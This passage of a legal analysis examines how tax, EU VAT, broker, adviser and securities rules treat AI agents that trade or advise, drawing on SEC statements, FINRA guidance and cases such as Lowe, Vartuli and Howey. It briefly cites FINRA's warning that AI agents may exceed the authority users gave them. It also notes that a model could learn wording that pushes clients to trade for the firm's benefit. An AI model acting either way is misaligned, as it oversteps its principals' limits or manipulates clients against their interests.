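Suppose a trust owns shares in thirty companies, and its agreement lets an AI agent change the proportions whenever it expects a gain. The trust is a business from the day the agreement takes effect, even if the agent makes no trades all year. It doesn't matter whether the software is a person, because the regulation concerns whether the power exists, not who holds it. Replacing a human fund manager with software would therefore leave the trust as taxable as before, whereas replacing Clara with software ended the company's permanent establishment.

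The answer is less clear if the agreement gives the software no choice. For example, the agreement might require the trust to hold equal amounts of each share and use a program to restore the balance every quarter. The trustee could argue that nobody has a power to vary anything, as in the Chase trusts. However, restoring the balance means selling shares that have risen and buying shares that have fallen, which the Chase trustee could not do. The rulings that the IRS lists in its staking guidance do not cover such a formula, and the safe harbour covers only trusts with a single asset.

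A trustee would also have to check who can change the program. If the agreement lets the sponsor adjust the formula, the sponsor may have the power to vary even though the program has no discretion. The advisers had a similar worry about the settings of staking software. An AI agent makes the problem worse, because a supplier that replaces the model with a newer version may change how the trust invests even if the written instructions stay the same.

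### Automated services in EU VAT

EU VAT law defines an electronically supplied service as one that is "essentially automated", involves "minimal human intervention" and would be impossible without information technology (European Commission, *Indicative list of electronically supplied services*). Since 2015, member states have charged VAT on sales of these services to consumers in the customer's country (Council of the EU, *Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1042/2013*, 2013). Many other services to consumers bear VAT in the supplier's country.

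The difference can affect how much tax is due and which country collects it. Suppose an adviser in a country with 17% VAT charges a family €100, before tax, for advice she writes and sends by email. The family lives in a country with 27% VAT. Her country collects €17, because a professional who advises by email is not supplying an electronic service. If her firm replaces her with an AI agent that gives the same advice, the family's country collects €27.

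The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) No 282/2011* (2011) treats teaching the same way. Automated distance teaching and workbooks that a computer marks are electronic services, but lessons in which the internet is "a tool simply for communication" between teacher and student are not. Calling the internet a tool takes these lessons out of the category because a person does the teaching.

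The VAT Committee, an advisory body of national officials, has agreed guidelines on "minimal human intervention" because the phrase determines where a service is taxable. Only the supplier's intervention counts, so a customer can type questions for hours without affecting the classification. The committee's paper *Electronically supplied services* (2016) shows that members also discussed the phrase in connection with online gambling, where either a program or a live dealer on camera may spin the wheel.

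The classification is harder to dispute when the software acts with more autonomy. If the firm's employee uses AI to draft an answer and then checks and rewrites it, officials could dispute whether human intervention was minimal. They would have little basis to do so if the AI agent answered alone.

Under the 2011 regulation, a supplier also needs suitable human and technical resources in a country to have a *fixed establishment* there, meaning a second place of business for VAT. VATupdate's *Zero-person companies operated by AI would create VAT tensions* (2026) reports that cloud infrastructure and autonomous agents alone are unlikely to be enough. The customer's country loses less than in the Clara example, because it receives the VAT on automated consumer services wherever the supplier is established. But officials still need someone to pursue for the tax, and VATupdate notes that EU rules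 rely on a human such as a director or founder.

### The household assistant in the four settings

To apply the three tests, suppose a foreign supplier runs the household assistant on rented cloud capacity in the families' country, an EU member state. For the American trust test, suppose instead that several families pool their savings in a trust whose agreement gives the assistant the powers in each setting.

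| Setting | Does the supplier have a permanent establishment? | Is the savings trust passive? | Is the assistant an electronic service for VAT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers or calculates on request | No | Yes, if nobody may change the investments | Yes |
| 2. Recommends and waits for approval | No | No, because whoever approves can change the investments | Yes, because the approval is the customer's |
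| 3. Acts alone inside fixed limits | No | Probably, if it buys the two named funds in fixed proportions | Yes |
| 4. Receives a goal and chooses its own actions | No | No | Yes, most clearly |

The first column would read "possibly" in every row if the supplier leased and ran its own server in the country. The contracts that the assistant makes in settings 3 and 4 do not matter, because it makes them for the family and the dependent-agent test concerns contracts made for the supplier. A human shopper who bought the family's groceries in the family's name would not give the supplier a permanent establishment either.

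In the trust column, the answer changes at setting 2 and may change back at setting 3. Adding human approval can make the trust a business, because a person who approves each purchase has the power to vary the investments. Software that must buy the same two funds in the same proportions does not have that power.

The VAT column could change if the supplier's staff did more of the work. If the supplier employed accountants to check every tax return before the assistant filed it, that part of the service might no longer be essentially automated, and VAT on it could be due in the supplier's country instead.

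## When does trading software make its supplier a broker?

The household assistant also invests the family's savings, and American securities law closely regulates people who trade for others. A firm that counts as a broker must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and owes its customers duties that an ordinary software company does not. Classification depends mainly on the firm's role in a trade and how it earns its money. In April 2026 SEC staff described a kind of trading software whose supplier can stay unregistered. Their conditions exclude software that makes trading decisions. They probably also exclude most assistants built on a language model, even if the user makes every decision.

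### What makes someone a broker

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as any person "engaged in the business of effecting transactions in securities for the ...". Securities include shares, bonds and units in funds. Congress did not define "effecting" or "engaged in the business", as the National Law Review's *Order Management System's SEC Settlement Leaves More Questions Than Answers* points out, so officials and courts weigh several factors. In its guide to registration, the SEC asks whether someone solicits investors, negotiates or executes trades, handles other people's money or securities, or receives pay that depends on the size or outcome of a trade. Someone who regularly finds buyers for a company's shares and keeps 5% of what they pay is probably a broker, but telling a colleague once to buy a share does not make someone a broker.

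The fee per trade has caused the most disagreement. According to Morgan Lewis' *Transaction-Based Compensation to Personal Services Entities Not Registered* (2025), some SEC staff letters treat such a fee alone as enough to require registration, while courts have preferred to look at everything the person does. This matters for software because a vendor can sell the same program for a monthly fee or a fee per trade. In 2021 the SEC settled charges that Neovest, which sold order-management software, had acted as an unregistered broker. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, warning of "an arbitrary line between firms based simply on their compensation model".

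Suppliers who are unsure can ask SEC staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff agree not to recommend enforcement if the company does only what it has described. In 2003 the staff gave one to Loffa, a company whose system passed on messages about trades. They noted that the parties would already have fixed the security, the amount and the price, and that Loffa would not accept or route orders.

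Two years later, CommandTRADE (2005) asked about software that went further. Users built their own trading strategies and could switch on an "automatic" mode. The program then watched the market and sent an order to the user's broker whenever the user's conditions were met, but only for stocks the user had selected. In SEC (2005), the staff gave the company the assurance it wanted. Sending orders without approval for each one therefore did not by itself make the supplier a broker.

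### The staff statement of April 2026

On 13 April 2026, the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets published its *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces*. It covers websites and apps that help people trade crypto asset securities, which are securities recorded on a blockchain, including digital versions of ordinary shares. Users hold these in a wallet, which is software or hardware that stores the secret key for authorising trades. The statement applies only if the wallet is self-custodial, meaning that neither its provider nor the interface can access the key.

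Suppose Maria wants 100 digital shares of company X. She enters the share, number and price in an app, which turns them into a command the blockchain can read, and she signs the command with her key. The app's supplier has taken part in a securities trade, and may well have charged for it. The staff will not object if the supplier does not register as a broker, provided it meets a list of conditions.

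The user has to set the terms of the trade. The app may fill in default settings, such as how far the final price may differ from the quoted one, but Maria must be able to change them, and the supplier must give her educational material to help her choose. If the default allows a difference of 0.5%, she could pay up to $10 more than the quoted price on a $2,000 purchase. The supplier must base the defaults on objective factors and review them periodically.

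The supplier may advertise the app with a line such as "Trade shares from your own wallet" but may not solicit specific trades with one such as "Buy X today."

The same share can trade on several venues, so the app may also show possible routes for the order. If it shows only one, Maria must be able to see any others. If it shows several, she must be able to sort them by factors such as price or speed. The app may not call a route the "most reliable" or otherwise comment on it, even if the comment is true. If the supplier owns one of the venues, it must disclose this and connect to that venue on the same terms as unrelated apps.

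The app may prepare trading instructions and show market data on routes only with software that runs on "pre-disclosed and objective parameters that are independently verifiable". An outsider should be able to read the parameters in advance and check that the software follows them. The app may not exercise discretion or make decisions about the trades or the market information it provides, except in the functions that the staff describe.

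The supplier may charge a flat fee or a fixed percentage of each trade, but not a higher rate for one share or venue than for another. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026) notes that the SEC has long regarded pay per trade as a "hallmark" of a broker. In this statement, the staff seem more concerned with whether the fee gives the supplier a reason to prefer one trade over another. For the same reason, they bar payment for order flow, which is money trading firms pay to receive customers' orders.

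The staff also list activities that the statement does not protect, including negotiating terms, giving advice or recommendations, arranging finance, valuing assets, holding or having access to users' funds, executing or settling trades, and taking or routing orders. A supplier that does any of these beyond what the conditions allow cannot rely on the statement.

### What the statement does not settle

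A supplier that fails a condition loses the staff's assurance but does not automatically become a broker. It must then argue that it falls outside the Exchange Act's definition, as it would have had to before April 2026.

The statement also has no legal force. The SEC's commissioners have neither approved nor disapproved it, and a court could disagree. It covers only the registration requirement, and some broker rules apply even to unregistered firms (Colby, Schwartz and Zweihorn, 2024, *What Is a Broker-Dealer?*). It does not apply to other securities, so Maria's app loses its protection if she uses it to buy the ordinary version of the same share. Unless the commissioners act first, the staff will treat the statement as withdrawn on 13 April 2031.

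The staff call the statement an interim step and have invited comments. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, objected to the statement's substance and the process behind it in its *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026). The SEC has turned informal assurances into rules before. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins recalled that the agency dealt with electronic trading systems in the 1990s through a series of no-action letters. It then adopted a regulation that let them operate as broker-dealers instead of meeting the requirements for a full stock exchange.

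### Two instructions

Suppose Maria gives her app one of two instructions, and X and her savings are both in digital form, so that the statement applies.

| Condition | "Buy 100 shares of X below $20" | "Keep my savings growing at moderate risk" |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets the terms | Met, because she fixes the share, the number and the highest price | Not met, because she fixes none of them |
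| No solicitation of specific trades | Met | Not met if the app proposes purchases |
| No advice or recommendations | Met | Not met |
| No discretion or decision-making | Met if the app only applies her terms | Not met |
| Software rules are disclosed and verifiable | Met by a fixed program, but probably not by a language model | Possible for a fixed formula, but not for a language model |
| No access to the user's funds | Met if she signs the trade herself | Met only if she signs every trade herself |

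The first instruction looks like the automatic mode that the staff accepted in 2005, but the last condition causes a problem. If the price falls to $19.80 while Maria is asleep, the app can either wait for her signature and perhaps miss the price, or sign for her, which requires access to her key and takes the supplier outside the statement. She could avoid this problem by signing an order with a $20 limit in advance and sending it to a venue that holds such orders until the price reaches the limit. CommandTRADE's users did not have this problem because their orders went to a registered broker, which held the account and executed the trade. Maria's trade may involve no broker at all, which probably helps explain why the staff were stricter.

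The second instruction fails almost every condition, whatever technology the supplier uses. Keeping 60% of the savings in shares and 40% in bonds would be the supplier's recommendation even if the supplier published the formula and anyone could verify that the software follows it. Having Maria approve each purchase would not help her supplier either, because the app would still be recommending it. Such an app may also make its supplier an investment adviser, a separate category for those who advise on securities for pay.

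### Why a language model fails even when the user decides

An app that uses a language model would probably fail some of the conditions even if Maria chose and signed every trade.

The requirement of verifiable rules is the hardest to meet. A supplier can publish the rules of a form with boxes for the share, the number and the price. A language model turns a sentence into a trade using billions of numbers learned in training, and publishing them would not let an outsider predict how it will interpret the next sentence. It might include fees in "below $20" one time and exclude them another. In Mehta's experiments, agents often took different steps when given the same question again, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

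A supplier could have the model fill in the form, let a fixed program prepare the command, and show Maria the result before she signs. That would remove most of the risk, but it might not satisfy the staff, because the condition covers software used for "preparing a user's trading instructions", and interpreting her sentence is arguably part of the preparation.

An app that converses raises further difficulties. A chart can show every price, but if Maria asks what is happening with X, a model has to choose which three of forty news stories to mention. That choice is discretion over market information, even though the app has not traded anything. If she asks which route is best or whether X is a good buy, a helpful answer breaks the rule against comments or the rule against recommendations. The supplier can train the model to refuse, but a model that refuses 99% of the time would still give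 a forbidden answer to 10,000 of a million such questions.

The conditions make sense for a supplier that wants to stay out of its users' decisions, because they require it to show in advance how its software could influence a trade. They are too broad for a model that only converts a sentence into a form for Maria to check. She runs little risk of buying something she did not choose, and the supplier has no more influence than the maker of an ordinary order form.

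### Clerical staff and AI agents at brokerage firms

Most brokerage firms must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC supervises. Their employees who deal in securities generally also have to pass exams and register with FINRA. FINRA Rule 1230 exempts employees whose functions are "solely and exclusively clerical or ministerial".

FINRA's rule does not treat accepting a customer's order as clerical work. An unregistered employee may occasionally write down the details of an order when no registered colleague is available, but a registered colleague must confirm them with the customer before entering the order. An employee who accepts "buy 100 shares of X below $20" by telephone must therefore be registered, even though the instruction leaves almost nothing to decide. The Department of Labor and the IRS identify ministerial or mechanical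 work by who decides on the substance, but FINRA's rule depends partly on the stage of the trade at which the employee works.

The exemption is for people, so software that accepts the same order needs neither the exemption nor registration. The brokerage remains responsible for the order. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (FINRA, January 2026), Greg Ruppert also notes that AI agents are not people.

FINRA's staff had asked member firms how they were using AI agents. Ruppert lists six types, from programs that talk with customers to "trade execution agents", which analyse markets, generate strategies and carry out trades with varying human oversight. He warns that AI agents may exceed the authority the user meant to give them and that long chains of steps are hard to audit. The publication creates no new requirements, but FINRA regards its existing rules as technology neutral, so they apply to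 a firm whether it uses an AI agent or an employee.

By December 2026, a quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA now suggests that firms keep AI agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, log the agents' activity in detail and decide who has the authority to shut them down. This advice is not a rule, and it contrasts with what some brokerages were already offering their customers.

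### Brokerages that let AI agents trade

On 27 May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account. At first the agents could trade only shares. An agent can see all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can place orders only in the separate one, and the customer can disconnect it at any time. The sample instructions in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* resemble the two that Maria gave. One is to buy $100 of a named stock whenever it falls by 2% or more in a day. Another is to search news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain.

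In late September Robinhood began offering its own agents, which run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers instruct the agents in plain English and can have them check the market every morning or trade overnight. By late September more than 150,000 customers had also opened accounts for agents they had connected themselves (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). The trading firms eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents. An executive told The Information that some of Robinhood's customers seem to use their agents mainly for research.

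Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours", including when an agent places orders without asking. Roberts reports that the company does not consider hosting agents financial advice and compares it to a customer asking the internet or a friend. The comparison works for information but not for placing trades, which a friend does not normally have the customer's permission to do.

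Robinhood also disclaims any responsibility to control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. This is easier to defend when the customer brings an agent from another company. But *Put institutional power to work*, which advertises Robinhood's own agents, carries the same disclaimer, even though Robinhood selects the models on offer and requires approval of each trade by default. The Exchange Act voids contract terms that waive compliance with it, so a disclaimer cannot remove Robinhood's duties as a registered broker. Robinhood's terms may still affect who bears a loss when nobody has broken a rule.

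Whether developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are brokers is an open question. Robinhood's customers will generally pay for its agents by the amount of text the models process. That charge does not depend on the size of a trade, which weighs against treating the developers as brokers under the traditional signs of broker status. Robinhood charges no commission on shares but earns money from customers' trading activity, so it gains if agents trade more often.

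### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026 seven House Democrats sent Atkins a letter with thirteen questions (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had formally approved agentic trading by any brokerage or AI developer, and whether a brokerage's duties are reduced when a customer uses an outside agent. Their seventh question was when "an AI agent or its developer" would have to register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser. They also asked the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in software that predicts investors' behaviour.

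The Exchange Act requires a person to register, so the AI agent itself fairly clearly cannot be a broker, for the same reason that it cannot be a legal agent. Its developer can be one, but the Act's definition of a broker does not make clear when. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) raises a similar uncertainty about investment advice, where the regulated firm could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the company that licenses it to users. It says the SEC may decide case by case through enforcement, with litigation that could last for years.

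The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a blog post, reported no public reply as of 13 August. By early December there still appears to have been no reply, and no rule on when developers must register.

### The household assistant as a broker

Suppose the family keeps its savings in ordinary funds at a registered brokerage that is independent of the assistant's supplier. The April statement does not apply to these funds, so whether the supplier is a broker depends on the Exchange Act's definition and the older letters. In every setting, the brokerage is a broker because it executes customers' orders, whether a person or software sends them, and the family is not, because it trades for its own account.

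| Setting | Is the supplier a broker? | What does the brokerage do? | What does the family decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers or calculates on request | No, it takes no part in a trade | Nothing, unless the family places an order itself | Everything |
| 2. Recommends and waits for approval | Probably not if it charges only a monthly fee | Executes the orders that the family approves | Whether to accept each proposal |
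| 3. Acts alone inside fixed limits | Probably not, as its role resembles CommandTRADE's | Executes orders within the family's limits | The two funds and the monthly maximum |
| 4. Receives a goal and chooses its own actions | Unsettled | Executes orders that the family may never see | The goal |

Not all the signs of a broker become stronger as the assistant gains autonomy. In setting 2 the supplier recommends specific purchases, while in setting 3 it sends the orders but makes no recommendations. If the family's funds were digital and the April statement applied, the supplier would fail the statement's conditions in both settings, for different reasons.

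In setting 4 the assistant selects the investments and sends the orders, so the supplier's case for staying unregistered is weakest. But human portfolio managers also select investments for clients and send orders to a brokerage, and the law usually regulates them as advisers, not brokers. Greater discretion may therefore make the supplier an adviser instead of a broker. Its fee could change that. A supplier that charges $10 a month looks like a software company or an adviser, while one that charges $1 per trade looks much more like a broker, even if the assistant makes the same trades.

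If the supplier also ran the brokerage, as Robinhood does with its own agents, it would already have registered, and the dispute would be about whether it had met its duties. If the family held digital shares in their own wallet and the assistant could sign transactions for them, there might be no brokerage. The supplier would then be the only possible broker, with access to the family's savings and no registered firm between its software and the market.

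## When does investment software count as giving advice or managing money?

A software supplier that is not a broker may still be an investment adviser, who has a legal duty to put each client's interests first. Courts decide this largely by asking whether the advice is personal. Under other rules, whether a firm manages its customers' accounts, and whether a scheme run for investors is itself a security, depends on who chooses the investments.

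### The adviser definition and the newsletter exception

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as any person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. The advice may come "directly or through publications or writings". The Act excludes the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

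The leading case on this exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran an investment advice firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because he had been convicted of misappropriating a client's money and other offenses. He kept publishing a newsletter that recommended particular shares to between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him.

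The Court ruled for Lowe. Five justices held that Congress had meant to regulate people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". Lowe's newsletters recommended specific shares without tailoring the advice to any reader's savings or needs. The newsletters were "bona fide" because the commentary was genuine and disinterested, and "regular" because he did not time them to market events. The majority noted in a footnote that the SEC had not shown that Lowe had authority over subscribers' money, made decisions for their accounts or had individual dealings with them about investments.

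Justice Byron White and two colleagues agreed that Lowe could publish, but for a different reason. They thought he was an adviser, since the definition expressly mentions publications, but that the constitutional protection of speech prevented the government from silencing him. White's reading fits the words better, because the majority's gives the mention of publications little effect. But the majority's reading is the law, and under it the dividing line is whether the advice is personalised.

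### A chatbot that anyone can use

A chatbot resembles Lowe's newsletter because the supplier offers the same product to everyone, but it also resembles a private consultation because its answers can depend on what each user writes. If Maria asks whether company X made a profit last year, any other user could receive the same reply. But if she writes that she is 58, has $200,000 and hopes to retire at 65, and asks whether to sell X, the reply concerns her alone.

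Lowe also advertised a telephone hotline for subscribers, which was close to the second kind of answer. The trial court let him publish but barred him from advising subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he did not contest the ban on personal advice by hotline. A chatbot that discusses Maria's retirement is closer to the hotline than to the newsletter. The U.S. Supreme Court also reasoned that the dangers of fraud and overreaching arise in personal communications but not in publications sold on an open market. Only Maria sees the chatbot's answer, so other people cannot compare and criticise it as thousands of readers could a newsletter's recommendation.

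The supplier's best reply is that the majority spoke of "fiduciary, person-to-person relationships", and no person at the company knows Maria exists. That reply is unconvincing if the product invites her to describe her finances, because she then receives what the justices described as personal advice, whether or not a human wrote it.

A better argument for the supplier of a general chatbot is that it is not in the business of advising on securities, as the definition requires. In a 1987 release, SEC staff looked at whether a firm presents itself as an adviser, charges for securities advice, or gives specific advice more than rarely. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may recommend shares thousands of times a day, yet these answers may be a tiny fraction of its output. The supplier therefore seems to be an adviser if judged by the number of such answers, but not if judged by its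 business as a whole.

American officials have not settled the question. The law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) concludes that a tool that generates investment advice "could potentially trigger" registration. In February 2026 Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, described an AI agent that a fund might train on its documents to answer investors' questions. According to Cadwalader's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue* (2026), he asked whether the model would "require registration as an investment adviser" and left the question open.

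### Signals to follow without thinking

A different statute and agency regulate advice on futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The Second Circuit's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000) concerned Recurrence, a trading system that Vartuli's company AVCO sold for $1,500 to $4,500. Later versions were computer programs. The customer connected a feed of current prices for Swiss franc or Japanese yen futures, and the program displayed instructions to buy or sell.

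AVCO told customers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing". One advertisement claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704, without mentioning that the trades were hypothetical. Sales exceeded $4 million, and people who traded on the signals lost substantial sums.

The Commodity Exchange Act requires commodity trading advisors to register, including those who advise through "electronic media". Vartuli, the only defendant to appeal, relied on *Lowe*. The judges doubted that Recurrence gave personal advice, since AVCO knew nothing about each customer's needs, but decided that this did not matter. The Act excludes publishers only if their advice is incidental to their business, and advice was AVCO's business. Recurrence's data was also not "regular", because the program produced a signal only when the market met certain conditions.

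Vartuli also argued that requiring AVCO to register before it could publish would violate the constitutional protection of speech. The judges answered that the signals, as AVCO sold them, were not protected speech because they were meant to produce action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". The judges said the customer was to be "an automaton", and that it made no constitutional difference whether a person or a circuit passed the signal to the market.

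In most of the tests discussed so far, a person supplies the judgment and the machine does the mechanical work, as when an employer sorts a spreadsheet by date of birth. With Recurrence, the program made the decisions and the customer carried them out, a role similar to that of the typist in tax law.

The judges inferred the customer's role from AVCO's marketing, not from what customers did. They accepted that some customers probably used Recurrence only for information, and that its output to them might be protected speech. They had the trial court narrow its order to automatic trading systems. They also warned that instructions from doctors or military officers do not lose their protection as speech merely because people obey them. One of the three judges agreed with the result but thought the court should not have discussed the Constitution. A year earlier, in the D.C. District Court's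 *Taucher v. Born* (1999), publishers of trading books, websites and software had won their challenge to the registration requirement.

AI suppliers could easily satisfy a test based on marketing. A supplier that tells users to think for themselves can present its output as information, even if most users approve every proposal without reading it. That argument would fail in setting 4, because the household assistant sends its orders straight to the brokerage and no one reads them before the trade.

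The seller in Vartuli might not have to register today. In March 2000 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission exempted advisors who neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor their advice to particular clients. AVCO's advertisements ran until 1997, before the exemption existed. A firm that sold the same program honestly today could probably rely on it, because the customer would still place each trade. If the program placed the trades itself, the firm would risk losing the exemption.

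### Robo-advisers and AI advisers

A robo-adviser collects a client's details online, chooses a portfolio by algorithm and usually manages it afterwards. The SEC (2017) described robo-advisers as registered investment advisers that use algorithms, so it assumed that automated personal advice is advice. In guidance that year, reprinted in the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), the SEC staff used "robo-adviser" for both the firm and its program, and held the firm to the same duties as any other adviser.

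The staff concentrated on points where a client would normally have been able to question a human being:

- The firm should explain that an algorithm manages the account, what the algorithm assumes, when staff might override it and how closely people watch individual accounts.
- Its questionnaire should gather enough information to support suitable advice, and should flag contradictory answers, such as a wish for high returns with no risk.
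- If a client picks a portfolio that does not fit those answers, the firm should consider warning them.
- The firm should test the code before and after release, and tell clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios.

This advice suits an algorithm that turns the same ten answers into the same portfolio every time. A language model's questions may cover debts with one client but not with another, and the firm cannot easily state the model's assumptions. Debevoise concludes that firms will need tools that identify which information led to a recommendation, and that "GenAI made me do it" is no defence. Advisers are unlikely to get more specific rules soon. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that the SEC's investment management director has told them not to wait for any.

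Some firms that offer AI-based services have registered with regulators. Coinbase Advisors, a subsidiary of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has been registered with the SEC since 27 May 2026, according to the data company FINTRX's *Coinbase Advisors*. On 16 June Coinbase announced its AI adviser for American members of its Coinbase One programme, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Expands App With AI Investment Adviser and Developer Platform*. Coinbase says the subsidiary is also a registered commodity trading advisor, so it accepts both the investment adviser status that Lowe avoided and the commodity trading advisor status that Vartuli resisted.

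Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), a summary that advisers must give to retail clients, describes a service that recommends digital assets, shares and derivatives through a language model. The company periodically reviews the model's output. It does not manage or monitor accounts, and making the recommended trades is "the sole responsibility of the client". The company charges no advisory fee, but affiliated companies that execute clients' trades may share their revenue with it. It acknowledges that this gives it a reason to steer clients towards those companies, and promises to act in the client's best interest.

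Registration as an adviser does not show that a firm's service is good. In March 2024 the SEC announced that Global Predictions, a registered adviser, would pay $175,000 to settle charges that it had, among other things, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

In July 2023, the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest like the one Coinbase Advisors discloses. The rules would have required brokers and advisers that used predictive technology with investors to eliminate or neutralise conflicts that put the firm's interests first, not just disclose them. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the aim was to stop firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investor. Critics objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include spreadsheets and simple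 calculators.

On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with thirteen others. The SEC's withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that any future action would start with a new proposal. Advisers still have a duty of loyalty, but they can generally keep a conflict of interest if they disclose it and the client gives informed consent. Disclosure and consent are weak protection against a model that has learned which wording makes a particular client trade.

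### Who has investment discretion?

The Securities Exchange Act defines investment discretion more narrowly than ordinary discretion. A person has it if they are authorised to decide which securities an account buys or sells, or if they make those decisions even though someone else is formally responsible for them.

Choosing only when to place a trade is a limited form of discretion. Under a FINRA rule, a brokerage employee needs a customer's written authority to use discretion, but not to choose the time or price of an order that day if the customer has specified the security and the amount. If Maria says "buy 100 shares of X today", the employee may decide whether to buy at 10 a.m. or 2 p.m. without written authority, but would need it if she said "buy $5,000 of something safe".

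Discretion in this sense depends on whether the client or the firm chooses the investments. The 2017 guidance describes robo-advisers as providing "discretionary asset management services", although most of them ran fixed algorithms. The firm that selects the formula decides what the client owns, so it exercises discretion even if its software makes no choices, as with the tax program in Rev. Rul. 85-189.

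Discretion can also turn a broker into an adviser. The Advisers Act excludes brokers whose advice is solely incidental to their brokerage and who receive no special compensation for it. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC said that unlimited discretion over a customer's account is not incidental. A brokerage that runs its own AI agents can therefore come under the Advisers Act when customers give those agents full control over investment choices.

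The part of the definition that looks at who in fact decides creates a problem for services like Coinbase's. A client who copies every recommendation without reading it is formally responsible, but the adviser has arguably made the decision. Regulators would struggle to apply this part to a firm that cannot see what its clients read, and most firms will treat the client's click as settling who decided.

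### Profits from the efforts of others

Securities law also covers schemes in which investors put in money and leave the work to others. In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), a Florida company sold strips of orange grove and offered a contract under which a related company would tend the trees and sell the fruit. Most buyers lived elsewhere and knew nothing about growing oranges. The Supreme Court held that the company had sold investment contracts, which are securities. It defined an investment contract as an arrangement in which a person invests money in a common enterprise and expects profits "solely from the efforts of the promoter or a third party". The seller of a security must register the offering and disclose the facts investors need, unless an exemption applies.

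Promoters tried to get around the word "solely" by giving buyers something to do. In *SEC v. Glenn W. Turner Enterprises* (1973), people who bought self-improvement courses could also earn commissions on sales to others. They had to find prospects and bring them to meetings, where the company's staff did most of the persuading. The Ninth Circuit held that this was still an investment contract. It asked whether people other than the investor made the "essential managerial efforts which affect the failure or success of the enterprise".

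Ministerial work is the opposite of managerial work. In *SEC v. Life Partners* (1996), a company sold investors interests in the life insurance policies of terminally ill people. If investors pay $60,000 for a $100,000 policy and the company covers the premiums, they make $40,000 whenever the insured person dies. Their return is about 67% if death comes after one year and about 11% a year if it comes after five. After the sale, the company held the policy, paid the premiums and collected the money. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered that work ministerial because it had little effect on the return.

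The company had used skill before the sale to evaluate the patients' health and negotiate prices. The majority held that this work could not by itself create an investment contract. Judge Patricia Wald dissented, and in 2005 the Eleventh Circuit declined to distinguish between work done before and after the sale in a similar case, *SEC v. Mutual Benefits*. The Eleventh Circuit's approach is more persuasive, because an investor depends on the estimate of a patient's life expectancy just as much after paying as before.

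SEC staff applied the distinction to staking in two statements in 2025. The May statement covered those who run the computers that check transactions, and custodians who stake customers' units for them. The staff considered their work "administrative or ministerial" because the network's rules set the rewards. This view does not cover a custodian that decides whether, when or how much to stake. The August statement took a similar approach to liquid staking, in which customers receive a tradable token as a receipt. The limits resemble those in the tax safe harbour for staking trusts. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw disagreed, partly because federal judges had allowed the SEC's cases over staking programmes at Coinbase and Binance to proceed.

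### An AI manager that nobody directs

Suppose a developer sells 10,000 tokens for $100 each, puts the $1 million into an account that an AI agent controls, and instructs the agent to invest it and pay the profits to token holders. The developer then gives up all ability to change or stop the agent. The holders do nothing except wait. Whether the tokens are securities depends on whether the agent's work counts as the efforts of others.

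The developer can argue that selling the agent does not create an investment contract. *Howey* refers to the efforts of a promoter or a third party, which suggests persons, and software is not a person. The developer did all its own work before the sale, as in *Life Partners*. Registration also assumes an issuer that can report on the business year after year, but here nobody is left to report, and no manager is hiding the reasons for any losses.

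The opposing argument starts from *Turner*, where the court considered whether someone other than the investor did the important work. The holders contribute no work and cannot give the agent instructions, so its efforts are not theirs. If the agent is an instrumentality, its choices are those of the person who set it running, just as a shop is bound by the orders its computer accepts at night. The comparison with *Life Partners* is also weak, because paying premiums hardly affected the return on an insurance policy, whereas the agent's choices after the sale determine whether the holders gain or lose.

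The case for treating the original sale as a sale of securities is stronger. At that point a human developer has information that buyers need, such as which model runs the agent, how the developer tested it and whether it favours the developer's other projects, and can disclose all of it before taking their money. The opposing argument is stronger against continuing duties, because a developer who truly has no control can do little more than repeat the original disclosures.

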